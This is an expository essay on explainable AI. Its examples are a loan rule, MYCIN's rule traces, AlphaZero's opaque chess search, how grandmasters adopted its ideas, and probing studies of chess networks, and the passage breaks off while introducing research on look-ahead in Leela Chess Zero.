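# Explanation and public acceptance of AI decisions, with the cases of AlphaZero and IBM Watson

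## What it means for a system to explain a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Users, regulators and people affected by automated decisions ask for such explanations, and they often insist that nobody should have to accept a decision from a system that cannot explain it. Two systems that became famous in the 2010s faced this objection. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level but gave no reasons for its moves. IBM sold a version of Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment, and critics complained that doctors could not see how it arrived at its advice.

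People on different sides of these arguments often mean different things by "explanation". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers regularly called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, or even defining it.

### A refused loan

Imagine a lender that decides on every application with one rule. Money is in thousands of euros, and the lender approves the loan if

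2 × income − 3 × debt − 20 × missed payments ≥ 20.

An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and one missed payment scores 60 − 30 − 20 = 10, and the lender refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, they could be asking how the system works in general, what caused this output, what would change it, or whether the decision was justified. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

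The rule itself answers the general question, for every applicant at once. For the cause of this particular refusal, the lender might offer a feature attribution, which is a set of numbers that divides credit for an output among the inputs. Compare the applicant with someone who earns 40, owes 10 and has never missed a payment. That person scores 50. The gap is 40 points, of which 20 come from income, 20 from the missed payment and none from debt. But compare the applicant with someone who earns 30, owes 5 and has a clean record, for a score of 45, and the gap of 35 splits into 15 points for debt and 20 for the missed payment, with nothing for income. The arithmetic is right both times, so an attribution means little until one knows the comparison behind it. (LIME and SHAP, the best-known attribution methods, produce numbers of this sort for models with no such simple formula.)

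What would change the output is the business of a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these as a way to explain automated decisions to the people who receive them. In their example, a bank turns down a customer who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The invented applicant could hear any of the following:

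- With an income of 35, the lender would have approved the loan.
- With a debt just below 6.7, the lender would have approved the loan.
- With no missed payment, the lender would have approved the loan.

All three are true, as are many combinations, such as an income of 32 together with a debt of 8. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the facts as little as possible, but which one that is depends on how change is measured. The cut in debt is smaller in euros, about 3,300 against 5,000, while the rise in income is smaller as a proportion, a sixth against a third. They do not settle on a measure, and they think several varied counterfactuals will often serve a person better than the single closest one. A lender that reports only one counterfactual is telling the truth, but it is also choosing which of several true explanations the person receives.

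The choice matters because applicants want different things from the answer. Someone who hopes to get the loan next year can use the figures for income and debt, but can do nothing about a payment missed in the past. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls this forward-looking use recourse and distinguishes it from contesting a decision, which means arguing that the decision was wrong and that the lender should reverse it. Suppose the applicant never missed a payment and the file contains a clerical error. If the lender reports the income counterfactual, the applicant sets out to earn another 5,000 euros and the error stays in the file. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that counterfactuals would help with contesting as well as with recourse. Huang and Grote are more pessimistic, partly because of faulty data. They propose letting people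 test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. An applicant who entered "no missed payments" and saw the refusal change to an approval would at least learn that the file recorded a missed payment.

These attributions and counterfactuals do not show whether the rule is justified. The rule treats one missed payment as equal to 10,000 euros of income. Whether the lender's repayment records support that rate or somebody guessed it, the attributions and counterfactuals would be the same.

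### Opacity and explanations after the fact

Anyone who has the lender's rule can check every figure above by hand. Most systems that people want explained cannot be checked this way. They are opaque, meaning that a given person cannot follow the route from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, names two sources of opacity, complexity that no human can take in and secrecy by an owner. A third is lack of training. If the lender keeps its rule as a trade secret, the system is opaque to the applicant but clear to the lender's staff. Even after the lender publishes the rule, the system stays opaque to an applicant who cannot read a formula. Publication removes secrecy and teaching can remedy lack of training, but neither does much about complexity.

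An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. Under Lipton's strict test, someone must be able to work through every step from the inputs and the model's parameters to the output in a reasonable time. The lender's rule passes this test. The test does not favour any type of model, and Lipton points out that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a model that passes. Rudin argues that the loss is often negligible where the data consist of meaningful variables, as in lending or criminal justice. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will reoffend. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules that needs only age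 and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending about as accurately.

When a model is not interpretable, a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation after the decision, without reading it directly from the calculation that made the decision. Such explanations can be useful, and Lipton notes that people mostly explain themselves this way, since nobody can report what their neurons did. But infinitely many explanations agree with any one decision, which Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare to drawing curves through a single data point. Only one of these explanations matches the process behind the decision, and readers may be unable to tell whether they have been given that one.

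### Faithful and plausible

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it sounds to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two, and said this could do the most harm in a courtroom. A judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

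Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending. Most use age and criminal history but not race. In the American data, though, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its outputs with the rule that black defendants are high-risk. Many readers would believe that explanation, given the history of American courts, but it would misdescribe how the first model calculates its predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin can say only that it may well not use race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history. The pattern ProPublica found could still matter a great deal for justice, since a score can disadvantage one group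 without using group membership as an input. But the pattern is in the outputs, so Rudin would call such findings "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

Rudin also argues more broadly that any explanation short of the model itself must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. This goes too far, since an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "With an income of 35, the lender would have approved the loan" leaves out nearly everything about the rule, and it is exactly true. Leaving things out becomes an error only when the explanation includes claims it can't support. The argument is stronger against stand-in models, which make their own predictions. If a stand-in agrees with the original in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are for outputs the original did not give. Even perfect agreement would not show that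 the two models use the same inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. This degree is hard to measure. Asking people to judge it does not work, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people does not work either, because unfaithful explanations can also help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasoning. Researchers have devised indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation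 marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and a recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Faithful explanations once took almost no extra effort. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an advisory system that helped doctors identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. An advisory system recommends an answer or action to a person who makes the final decision. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, which the group had collected from experts, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. Rule 009, for instance, says that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (round), there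 is strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale up to 1, that it is *Neisseria*.

MYCIN's explanation component, the part that tells a user why the system gave a particular output, began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the project's own history, the programmers had a command called RULE that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, turned RULE into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

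*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a doctor used MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. When MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor typed WHY. The program printed Rule 037 in English and separated the conditions already established (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative", able to live with or without oxygen) from the one still open. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave strong evidence that the organism belonged to a family called *Enterobacteriaceae*. A second WHY brought up Rule 003, which used the family to identify the exact organism. HOW traced the reasoning in the opposite direction. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism was facultative, it printed the conclusions of Rule 027.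 When the doctor asked the same about the stain, it printed that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question 11.

The program could do this because it kept a record of the session as a tree. Each node stood for a goal, such as finding the organism's identity, and stored the question or rules the program had used to reach it, whether each rule had succeeded, and, if not, which condition had failed. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. Because it stored failures, a doctor could also ask why it had not used some piece of information. The programmers had built every rule from a library of about 60 parts, each with a template for translating it into English, so the program could explain a conclusion by displaying the rules that had produced it. Scott and colleagues note that the explanation component did not read the code that chose which rule to try next,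 so its answers on that subject were only as good as the programmers' own description.

Scott and colleagues assumed that doctors were more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions, and a 1981 survey later found that physicians did want such explanations. Acceptance here means willingness to use a system or abide by its decision. Researchers measure it by ratings of fairness or trust, by use, or by intention to appeal. A doctor who follows every recommendation accepts the system fully but does not rely on it appropriately, because appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

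### Why a neural network has no rules to print

A neural network computes its output by multiplying its inputs by numbers called weights, adding up the results, passing the sums through a simple function, and repeating this layer after layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the examples. If the lender replaced its rule with a small network of two layers with a hundred units each, there would be 300 weights between the three inputs and the first layer, 10,000 between the two layers, and 100 before the output. Each application would go through a calculation with 10,400 weights. Modern networks have billions. No expert wrote any of these weights to stand for a fact about borrowers, and none comes with an English translation the way Rule 037 did.

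The owner of such a network can print every weight and every intermediate sum, and the printout would be an exact record of the decision. Sheh and Monteath accept this but add that nobody could use such a record for a problem of real size. MYCIN's record was readable because people had put the program's knowledge into words before it ran. With a network, someone has to put the record into words afterwards and then show that the description is accurate.

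### What a rule trace leaves out

Even MYCIN's explanations disappointed William Clancey, who had worked on them. When he tried to turn the program into GUIDON, a tutor for medical students, he found that showing students the rules taught them surprisingly little. The plainest example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule and show that it had applied it, but it could not explain what was wrong with tetracycline, because nobody had included the chemistry or the social preference behind the rule. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want their children to have black teeth.

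Other gaps were harder to see. The strength numbers on many rules combined how probable a diagnosis was with how harmful it would be to miss, so a doctor who read "0.8" could not tell how much of it reflected evidence. Some questions came before others for no medical reason, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order someone had typed them in. The experts could not always fill these gaps. Clancey reports that doctors often could not say why their own rules were correct, or offered reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had taken. A satisfying reason can also be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, though Clancey still thought it a good memory aid.

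The trace lacked a justification. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, makes a distinction that applies to both MYCIN and the lender. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) adds that a justification has to show the decision to be right and just. By that standard, a lender can explain a refusal perfectly and still have no justification for it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that the people involved may not agree on what counts as a justification, since a reason that satisfies the decision-maker may not satisfy the person affected. The difference between explanation and justification matters most to someone who wants a decision overturned. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for a challenge on four levels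 by how strongly they support a reversal. The strongest grounds are that the decision was wrong about the person and that it was wrong about what the person's data warranted. Explanations, even combined with human intuition, reach only the two lowest levels.

Justification is also possible without explanation, at least in part. Huang and Grote treat justification as mainly a question about the whole model and its use on everyone. One part of it is reliability, which developers usually establish by testing the model on cases it has not seen before. These tests do not require anyone to follow the model's calculation. They do assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, and Lipton describes a medical model for which they would not have. The model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, and it rated patients who also had asthma as being at lower risk than the rest. In the hospital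 records these patients did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on the old records could not have revealed this danger, but a doctor who saw that it counted asthma in a patient's favour would have had reason to question it.

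## Why AlphaZero could not say why it chose a move

DeepMind's December 2017 paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al.) reported that AlphaZero had learned chess in nine hours from only the rules. The program started from random play and played about 44 million games against itself. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship, it won 28 games and drew 72. Nobody had given it any advice on strategy, so it had nothing like MYCIN's Rule 037 to display in answer to a WHY command. It still followed a definite procedure for choosing a move, and a person can work through one step of it by hand.

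### Two kinds of number and a search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the board position and assigns each legal move a probability P, a first estimate of the share of the search that move will receive. It also assigns the position a value, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Training on self-play games moves the probabilities towards the shares the search finally gave each move, and the value towards the actual result.

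The search looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. For each move in the tree it stores P, the number of visits so far, and Q, the average value of the positions it has evaluated after that move. Every simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The formula comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program AlphaZero is based on. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives it in full. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves with a high P, but it shrinks as a move is visited more, so the search keeps returning to moves it has visited less often.

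In an invented position, White's knight is under attack. White can retreat it, sacrifice it for an attack, or push a pawn elsewhere. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Sacrifice | 0.1 | 9 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 10 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Pawn push | 0.3 | 31 | 0.00 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 32 = 0.14 | 0.14 |

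The next simulation follows the sacrifice. It then applies the same formula to Black's replies, from Black's point of view, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search averages the new value into the Q of every move along the path. If the value is 0.30 for White, the sacrifice's Q rises to 0.21, its score stays at about 0.35, and the following simulation tries the sacrifice again. If the value is −0.90, Q falls to 0.09 and the score to 0.23, and the search returns to the retreat.

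When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. After 100 visits in total, that would be the retreat, even though the sacrifice has a higher score. But if the three averages stayed as they are in the table, the sacrifice would catch up after about 285 visits. After 800, the number of simulations AlphaZero ran for each move in training, the sacrifice would have about 500 visits and the retreat about 235, so AlphaZero would sacrifice the knight. In the match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and searched 80,000 positions a second, so the actual visit counts ran into the millions.

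AlphaZero chooses its move from these numbers. If a spectator asks why it gave up the knight, the true answer is that the sacrifice had the most visits. It got them because its average value was higher than the retreat's, and the average was higher because the network gave high values to the positions that followed. If the spectator then asks what is so good about those positions, the only answer left is the multiplication of weights, and nothing in that calculation is labelled "exposed king" or "trapped bishop". No single line of play justified the move either, because Q is an average over a great many lines.

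The full account that followed in 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, includes a record of this kind for one position from a game against Stockfish. It shows the search after a hundred simulations, a thousand, and so on up to a million, with the ten most visited positions and their values each time. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed one to d5. A reader can see the preference for d5 form, but the record does not explain why that move is better.

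Some of AlphaZero's preferences may have no chess reason behind them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compares the networks from four separate training runs in a standard opening position, where Black usually either pushes a pawn or brings out a knight. One network gave the pawn move a probability of 89% and the knight move 6%, while another gave the pawn move 2% and the knight move 93%. A faithful explanation of why the first network preferred the pawn move would have to mention how its training run happened to go.

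### The knight on h6

*AlphaZero – What's Missing?* (Bratko, 2018) analyses in detail the best-known example of an unexplained move, which comes from the 2017 match. After 18 moves AlphaZero, playing White, had a knight on h6, deep in Black's half, where either the black king or the black queen could capture it. The only safe retreat was to g4. Bratko thinks any reasonable human would have played it, and ordinary chess programs recommended it too, although Black would then have won a pawn and stood somewhat better.

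AlphaZero instead moved a rook from f1 to e1 (19 Re1) and left the knight where it was. Stockfish took the knight with its king. A typical program would now have rated Stockfish's position as considerably better, and AlphaZero seemed to have very little in return. On move 26 AlphaZero withdrew its queen to the corner square h1, where it looked useless but stood behind a bishop and supported that bishop's move to the centre. After the two sides exchanged bishops, the queen came back into the game across the light squares that Stockfish's bishop had been guarding. By move 39, twenty moves after the sacrifice, AlphaZero had a rook against Stockfish's knight, and it went on to win.

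Bratko's account of the queen and the light squares explains well why the sacrifice worked, and a strong player can check it on a board. It may not be a faithful explanation of why AlphaZero played the move, since nobody has shown that the light squares were the reason for the visit counts. Bratko himself calls it very hard to explain clearly how the program found the move, and writes that the search and the network "somehow" produced such a deep judgement.

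Bratko does offer a guess. Advantages such as extra space or an opponent's weak pawns can take many moves to turn into captured pieces. A search that follows a few promising lines a long way may reach that point, while one that examines nearly everything runs out of time first. The guess is reasonable, but his description of the search is partly wrong. He says AlphaZero simulates random games from the current position and counts the favourable outcomes. Older programs did this, as did the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero dropped the practice, as Silver and colleagues state explicitly, and AlphaZero kept the simpler search, in which a simulation stops at the first new position and the network evaluates it. The mistake is easy to make because the method is still called "Monte Carlo tree search", after the casino, and DeepMind's own description uses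 the phrase "simulated games".

The correction strengthens Bratko's complaint. A program that played games to the end could at least report that White won 60 out of 100 of them after the sacrifice, which is a reason of a sort that a listener could understand without knowing anything about neural networks. AlphaZero's values are its network's estimates, so any explanation of a move depends on a network that nobody can interpret.

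### Michie's three criteria

Bratko wanted a program that comments on its own games, so that people could learn new ideas from it. To show how much there might be to learn, he estimates that AlphaZero had played about 6.9 million games against itself when it reached the level of the best human players. A standard database of all the important games in human chess history holds 7.1 million, though he admits that the comparison is crude. Still, AlphaZero's games produced a set of weights rather than anything like the large literature on strategy that human players wrote from theirs.

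To say what is missing, Bratko goes back to Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, who in 1988 set out three criteria for a learning program:

- Under the weak criterion, the program gets better at its task through experience.
- Under the strong criterion, it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules.
- Under the ultra-strong criterion, people can also use that statement to get better at the task themselves.

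AlphaZero met the weak criterion by a wide margin, but in Bratko's view its developers paid no attention to the other two. A program could meet the strong criterion with ten thousand pages of rules that no player could use, so the ultra-strong criterion measures how well people perform after reading the rules. It therefore tests whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful to the program's reasoning. The criteria also concern what a program has learned in general, so a program might produce an excellent handbook of strategy without explaining to a spectator why it played 19 Re1.

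Strong players rely on judgements they cannot put into words. A commentator at the 2024 World Championship pointed to some weak squares and admitted, "I cannot explain but still they're quite ugly". The commentator could still name the squares and call them weak, so another player would know where to look. AlphaZero's output contains no such words, so Bratko is arguably not asking more of it than people ask of a grandmaster. To get even a partial explanation, researchers have had to look for chess concepts inside the network and try to teach them to grandmasters.

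### Stockfish before and after 2020

In 2017 Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, judged a position by features that people had written down, including the value of the pieces, their freedom to move, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results, so its evaluation had the same form as the lender's rule for loans. If it put White ahead by 1.2 pawns, a user could ask for the breakdown and perhaps find 1.0 for an extra pawn, 0.5 for king safety and −0.3 for pawn structure. Its search assumed that both sides would play the best moves it could find, so a move's score came from the position at the end of a single line of play. The user could play through that line and read the breakdown for its final position.

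In *Chess, Artificial Intelligence, and Epistemic Opacity*, Grünke (2019) compares the designs of AlphaZero and Stockfish and argues that AlphaZero's success came with an increase in opacity. This is clearly right about how the programs evaluate positions, but the contrast is less sharp for the programs as a whole, because nobody could follow Stockfish's search through 70 million positions a second. Stockfish also owed its strength to that search, not to the evaluation that people could read. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 interview in The Gradient, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler remarks that much of what the old Stockfish evaluation "sees immediately is wrong", and that the search then corrected it.

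Programs of AlphaZero's type are nearly the opposite. Sadler mentions Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method. Its network probably plays like a strong International Master, one title below grandmaster, without looking ahead. Sadler says a player would want to learn from this kind of knowledge, which is entirely in the weights. According to the philosopher Boge, who has written with Grünke on the opacity of AI, people may not know what such a system has learned, and this is a separate dimension of the problem from being unable to follow how it calculates.

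Stockfish moved towards AlphaZero's approach with version 12, released in 2020, which introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions but kept the engine's own kind of search. According to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), the change immediately added 80 points to Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. A player rated 80 points above an opponent can expect to take about 61% of the points in a match. The same paper classes the network as a black box, even though it is shallow by modern standards. *Beyond Stockfish and Leela* (Hartmann, 2025) reports that every top engine now evaluates positions with a neural network. The top engines therefore no longer use the readable kind of evaluation that made AlphaZero look opaque by comparison in 2017.

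Rudin argues that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy. In chess, the developers could measure the loss, and they gave up readability to avoid it. But the 80-point difference is only between one hand-written evaluation and one network, so a better interpretable model might have lost less. Rudin's argument also concerns data whose variables are already meaningful, whereas much of the skill in chess lies in working out which features of the raw position matter.

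### How chess players took up its ideas

If people needed an explanation before they would accept a system's decisions, chess players should have been slow to trust AlphaZero. Yet many of the early objections were about whether its match against Stockfish had been fair. The programs had run on very different hardware, and Stockfish had played at a fixed minute per move with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. *AlphaZero just wants to play* (2018) acknowledges that some of these objections were valid, but still urges anyone who understands chess to watch the tenth game. DeepMind could answer such doubts with more games. In their 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues report a 1,000-game match, played with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves,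 both by large margins.

Leading players soon copied AlphaZero. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) studied the effect of AI on professional chess, partly through 271 hours of commentary on world championships and their qualifying tournaments from 2013 to 2024. Players had traditionally regarded early pawn advances at the edge of the board as slow and possibly weakening, but AlphaZero and Leela often used them to restrict their opponents. Grandmasters adopted the idea almost at once, and it is now common at the top level. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said that he sometimes considered during games what AlphaZero would do. His team was among the first to draw on the program, and in 2019 he went unbeaten in classical chess, although nobody can tell how much of that was due to AlphaZero.

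AlphaZero explained none of this, so players made their own explanations. DeepMind invited Sadler and Natasha Regan to analyse the games, and the two wrote a book that sorts AlphaZero's play into recurring patterns. Sadler told The Gradient that he has engines play many games from the same position under different conditions, then looks for what the successful games have in common until he can conclude, for instance, that White must exchange queens. This produces a human, post-hoc explanation that may not match anything in the network, and for Sadler's purposes it does not have to. Peter Heine Nielsen, Carlsen's assistant, once presented an idea as inspired by AlphaZero, which struck Sadler because he had never seen AlphaZero play anything like it. The idea was doubtful as an account of the program, but Sadler still found the reasoning impressive.

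Players learned from AlphaZero's examples, without any explicit statement from the program. In Michie's terms, they got the benefit that the ultra-strong criterion requires, although AlphaZero had not met the strong one. This weakens Bratko's case a little, because people learned some of AlphaZero's knowledge even though he was right that it could not describe it.

Professionals now memorise long sequences of opening moves that engines recommend, but Anicker reports that they often don't understand these moves well enough. When an opponent leaves the prepared line, they may go wrong within a few moves. One commentator in 2024 called the gap between a player's computer preparation and the player's own understanding "terrible". Some grandmasters exploit this gap by deliberately choosing slightly inferior moves, so that their opponents have to think for themselves sooner. The players who memorise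 engine lines already fully accept the engine's advice, so an explanation would not make them accept it more, but it might help them after the prepared moves end.

Chess made this sort of acceptance unusually easy. Every game ends in a win or a draw, ratings summarize thousands of games, and anyone who doubts an engine's strength can play against it. Players can also test individual moves. A grandmaster who distrusts a pawn advance can try every reply that comes to mind and see how the engine responds. The stakes are also low, since a player who adopts a bad idea loses only a game, and nobody has to adopt it.

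So the claim that people will not accept a system without an explanation is false as a general rule. But chess is weaker evidence about the situations that usually prompt the claim, because players chose to use AlphaZero's ideas and did not have to abide by a decision it had made about them, as a refused borrower does. Anicker also warns against assuming that other fields will follow chess, and expects people to resist AI for longer where skill is hard to measure, as in journalism. Medicine can measure some things, such as the accuracy of a diagnosis from a scan. But a doctor weighing advice on one patient's cancer treatment may wait months for the result and will never see how the same patient would have done on a different drug, so the doctor has more cause to ask for the reasons.

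## What researchers have found inside game-playing networks

AlphaZero's network could contain ideas such as "exposed king" even though it was trained without human games and nothing in its calculation is labelled that way. If it does compute something like king safety, a person could explain its choices partly in words that players already know. Otherwise, an explanation in those words might sound plausible but could not accurately describe how the network made its choices.

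### How a probe works

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a known concept from the activations of one layer. Researchers run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights, without changing the network, until its predictions fit the concept's known values.

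Suppose a layer had only three activations, and training produced this probe for king safety:

0.5 × first − 2 × second + 0 × third + 0.1

In a position where the activations are 3, 0.4 and 7, the probe predicts 1.5 − 0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the king-safety formula in Stockfish's old evaluation gives 0.9 for the same position, the probe is off by 0.1.

McGrath and colleagues, whose team included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used this method in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took the parts of Stockfish's evaluation as concepts and programmed 116 more, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. For each concept, they trained separate probes on every layer of many versions of the network saved during training. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 new ones. For concepts with a numerical value,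 the score, r², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. A score of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors total a quarter of those from guessing the average.

The board position already determines each of these concepts, so the network cannot add information about them, but it can make the information easier to read. Whether White can capture the black queen depends on how several pieces stand in relation to each other, which a weighted sum of piece locations represents poorly. If a probe fails on the raw board and on an untrained network but succeeds on the eighth layer of the trained one, the network has learned to do part of the computation needed to identify the concept.

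### What AlphaZero's layers contained

For many concepts the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then improved quickly. In the trained network their accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers or so and levelled off. The longer preprint of the study shows how much the results differed from concept to concept:

| Concept | What the probes found in the trained network |
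|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises through all the layers |
| Player can capture the enemy queen | High accuracy |
| Stockfish's combined score for threats | Fairly low accuracy, with a peak in the early layers and a sharp drop later |
| Some pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low accuracy, and near zero for a few concepts |

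Some of the failures may come from the method. The training penalised probes for using many activations, and pawn concepts tend to depend on many squares at once.

McGrath and colleagues found a pattern in the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore an imminent capture because its search finishes any exchange before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network must account for the next capture itself.

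The team also tried to predict the value AlphaZero assigned to a position from a few concepts. Material, the worth of the pieces on the board, began to matter after 2,000 training steps, while king safety and mobility became important only at about 32,000. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these results, compared games between versions of the program and described much the same order. In his view, the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, and the one from 64,000 steps improved on its predecessor mainly in how it handled king safety.

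AlphaZero's network contains something close to many human ideas, although nobody put them there. But this knowledge is concentrated in the first half of the network, while the layers closest to the decision that a spectator wants explained are in the second half. McGrath and colleagues infer that these later layers either select the move or compute features outside the researchers' list, and most of the patterns that an automatic method found in them remain unexplained.

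### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

If the lender from the loan example replaced its rule with a network, and older applicants tended to have higher incomes, a probe might predict an applicant's age quite well from the network's activations, even though the network had never received anyone's age. A chess probe can go wrong in the same way, by detecting something that merely tends to accompany king safety. McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes show correlation, not causation.

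Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept and seeing whether the output changes. This is difficult in chess because changing one concept often changes others. For example, if a queen under attack is also shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but this may put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

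In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Reykjavík University, 2024), Pálsson tried another approach with Stockfish's network. For each of six concepts, such as an advantage in queens or a pair of bishops, Pálsson trained one network on normal data and another on data without that concept, then had the two play each other. The number of Elo points the second network lost measured the concept's importance. Pálsson compared this measure with how accurately probes detected each concept and found a correlation of 0.69, which the thesis calls moderate. With only six concepts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 1. A better guide to importance was how far a probe's accuracy fell when the concept was removed from the training data, which had a correlation of 0.92 with importance when Pálsson used a more complex probe.

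Probes can also fail to detect information that a network contains. Pálsson trained a separate network to compress chess positions and restore them. The network got better at restoring whether White had a queen, so the compressed version must have contained that information, but the linear probe did not detect the improvement. A low probe score for a pawn concept in AlphaZero is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

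When a program also searches, its network only partly explains its moves. Pálsson describes experiments by Lovering and colleagues, who gave a version of AlphaZero for the board game Hex positions that it could solve only if it grasped a certain concept. With search switched on, the program passed these tests earlier in training than probes found the concept in its network. An explanation of its moves at that stage based on the network alone would have missed the concept.

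Familiar chess concepts can misrepresent how Stockfish's network evaluates positions. Pálsson tried to reproduce the network's evaluations with a weighted sum of the old hand-written concepts, which accounted for about half of the variation. King safety contributed less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as it had to the old one. In two positions that Pálsson analyses, the old formula favours the attacker, mainly because of king safety, while the network correctly gives the defender a slight advantage. Using the old formula to explain the network's evaluation of such positions would wrongly suggest that the attacker is better because of king safety.

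### Looking ahead inside Leela

The most direct evidence that a network uses a recognisable chess idea comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). The researchers examined whether Leela Chess Zero's network takes later moves into account or only recognises promising patterns on the current board. They ran the network without its search, so it had to choose a move after a single pass through its layers.

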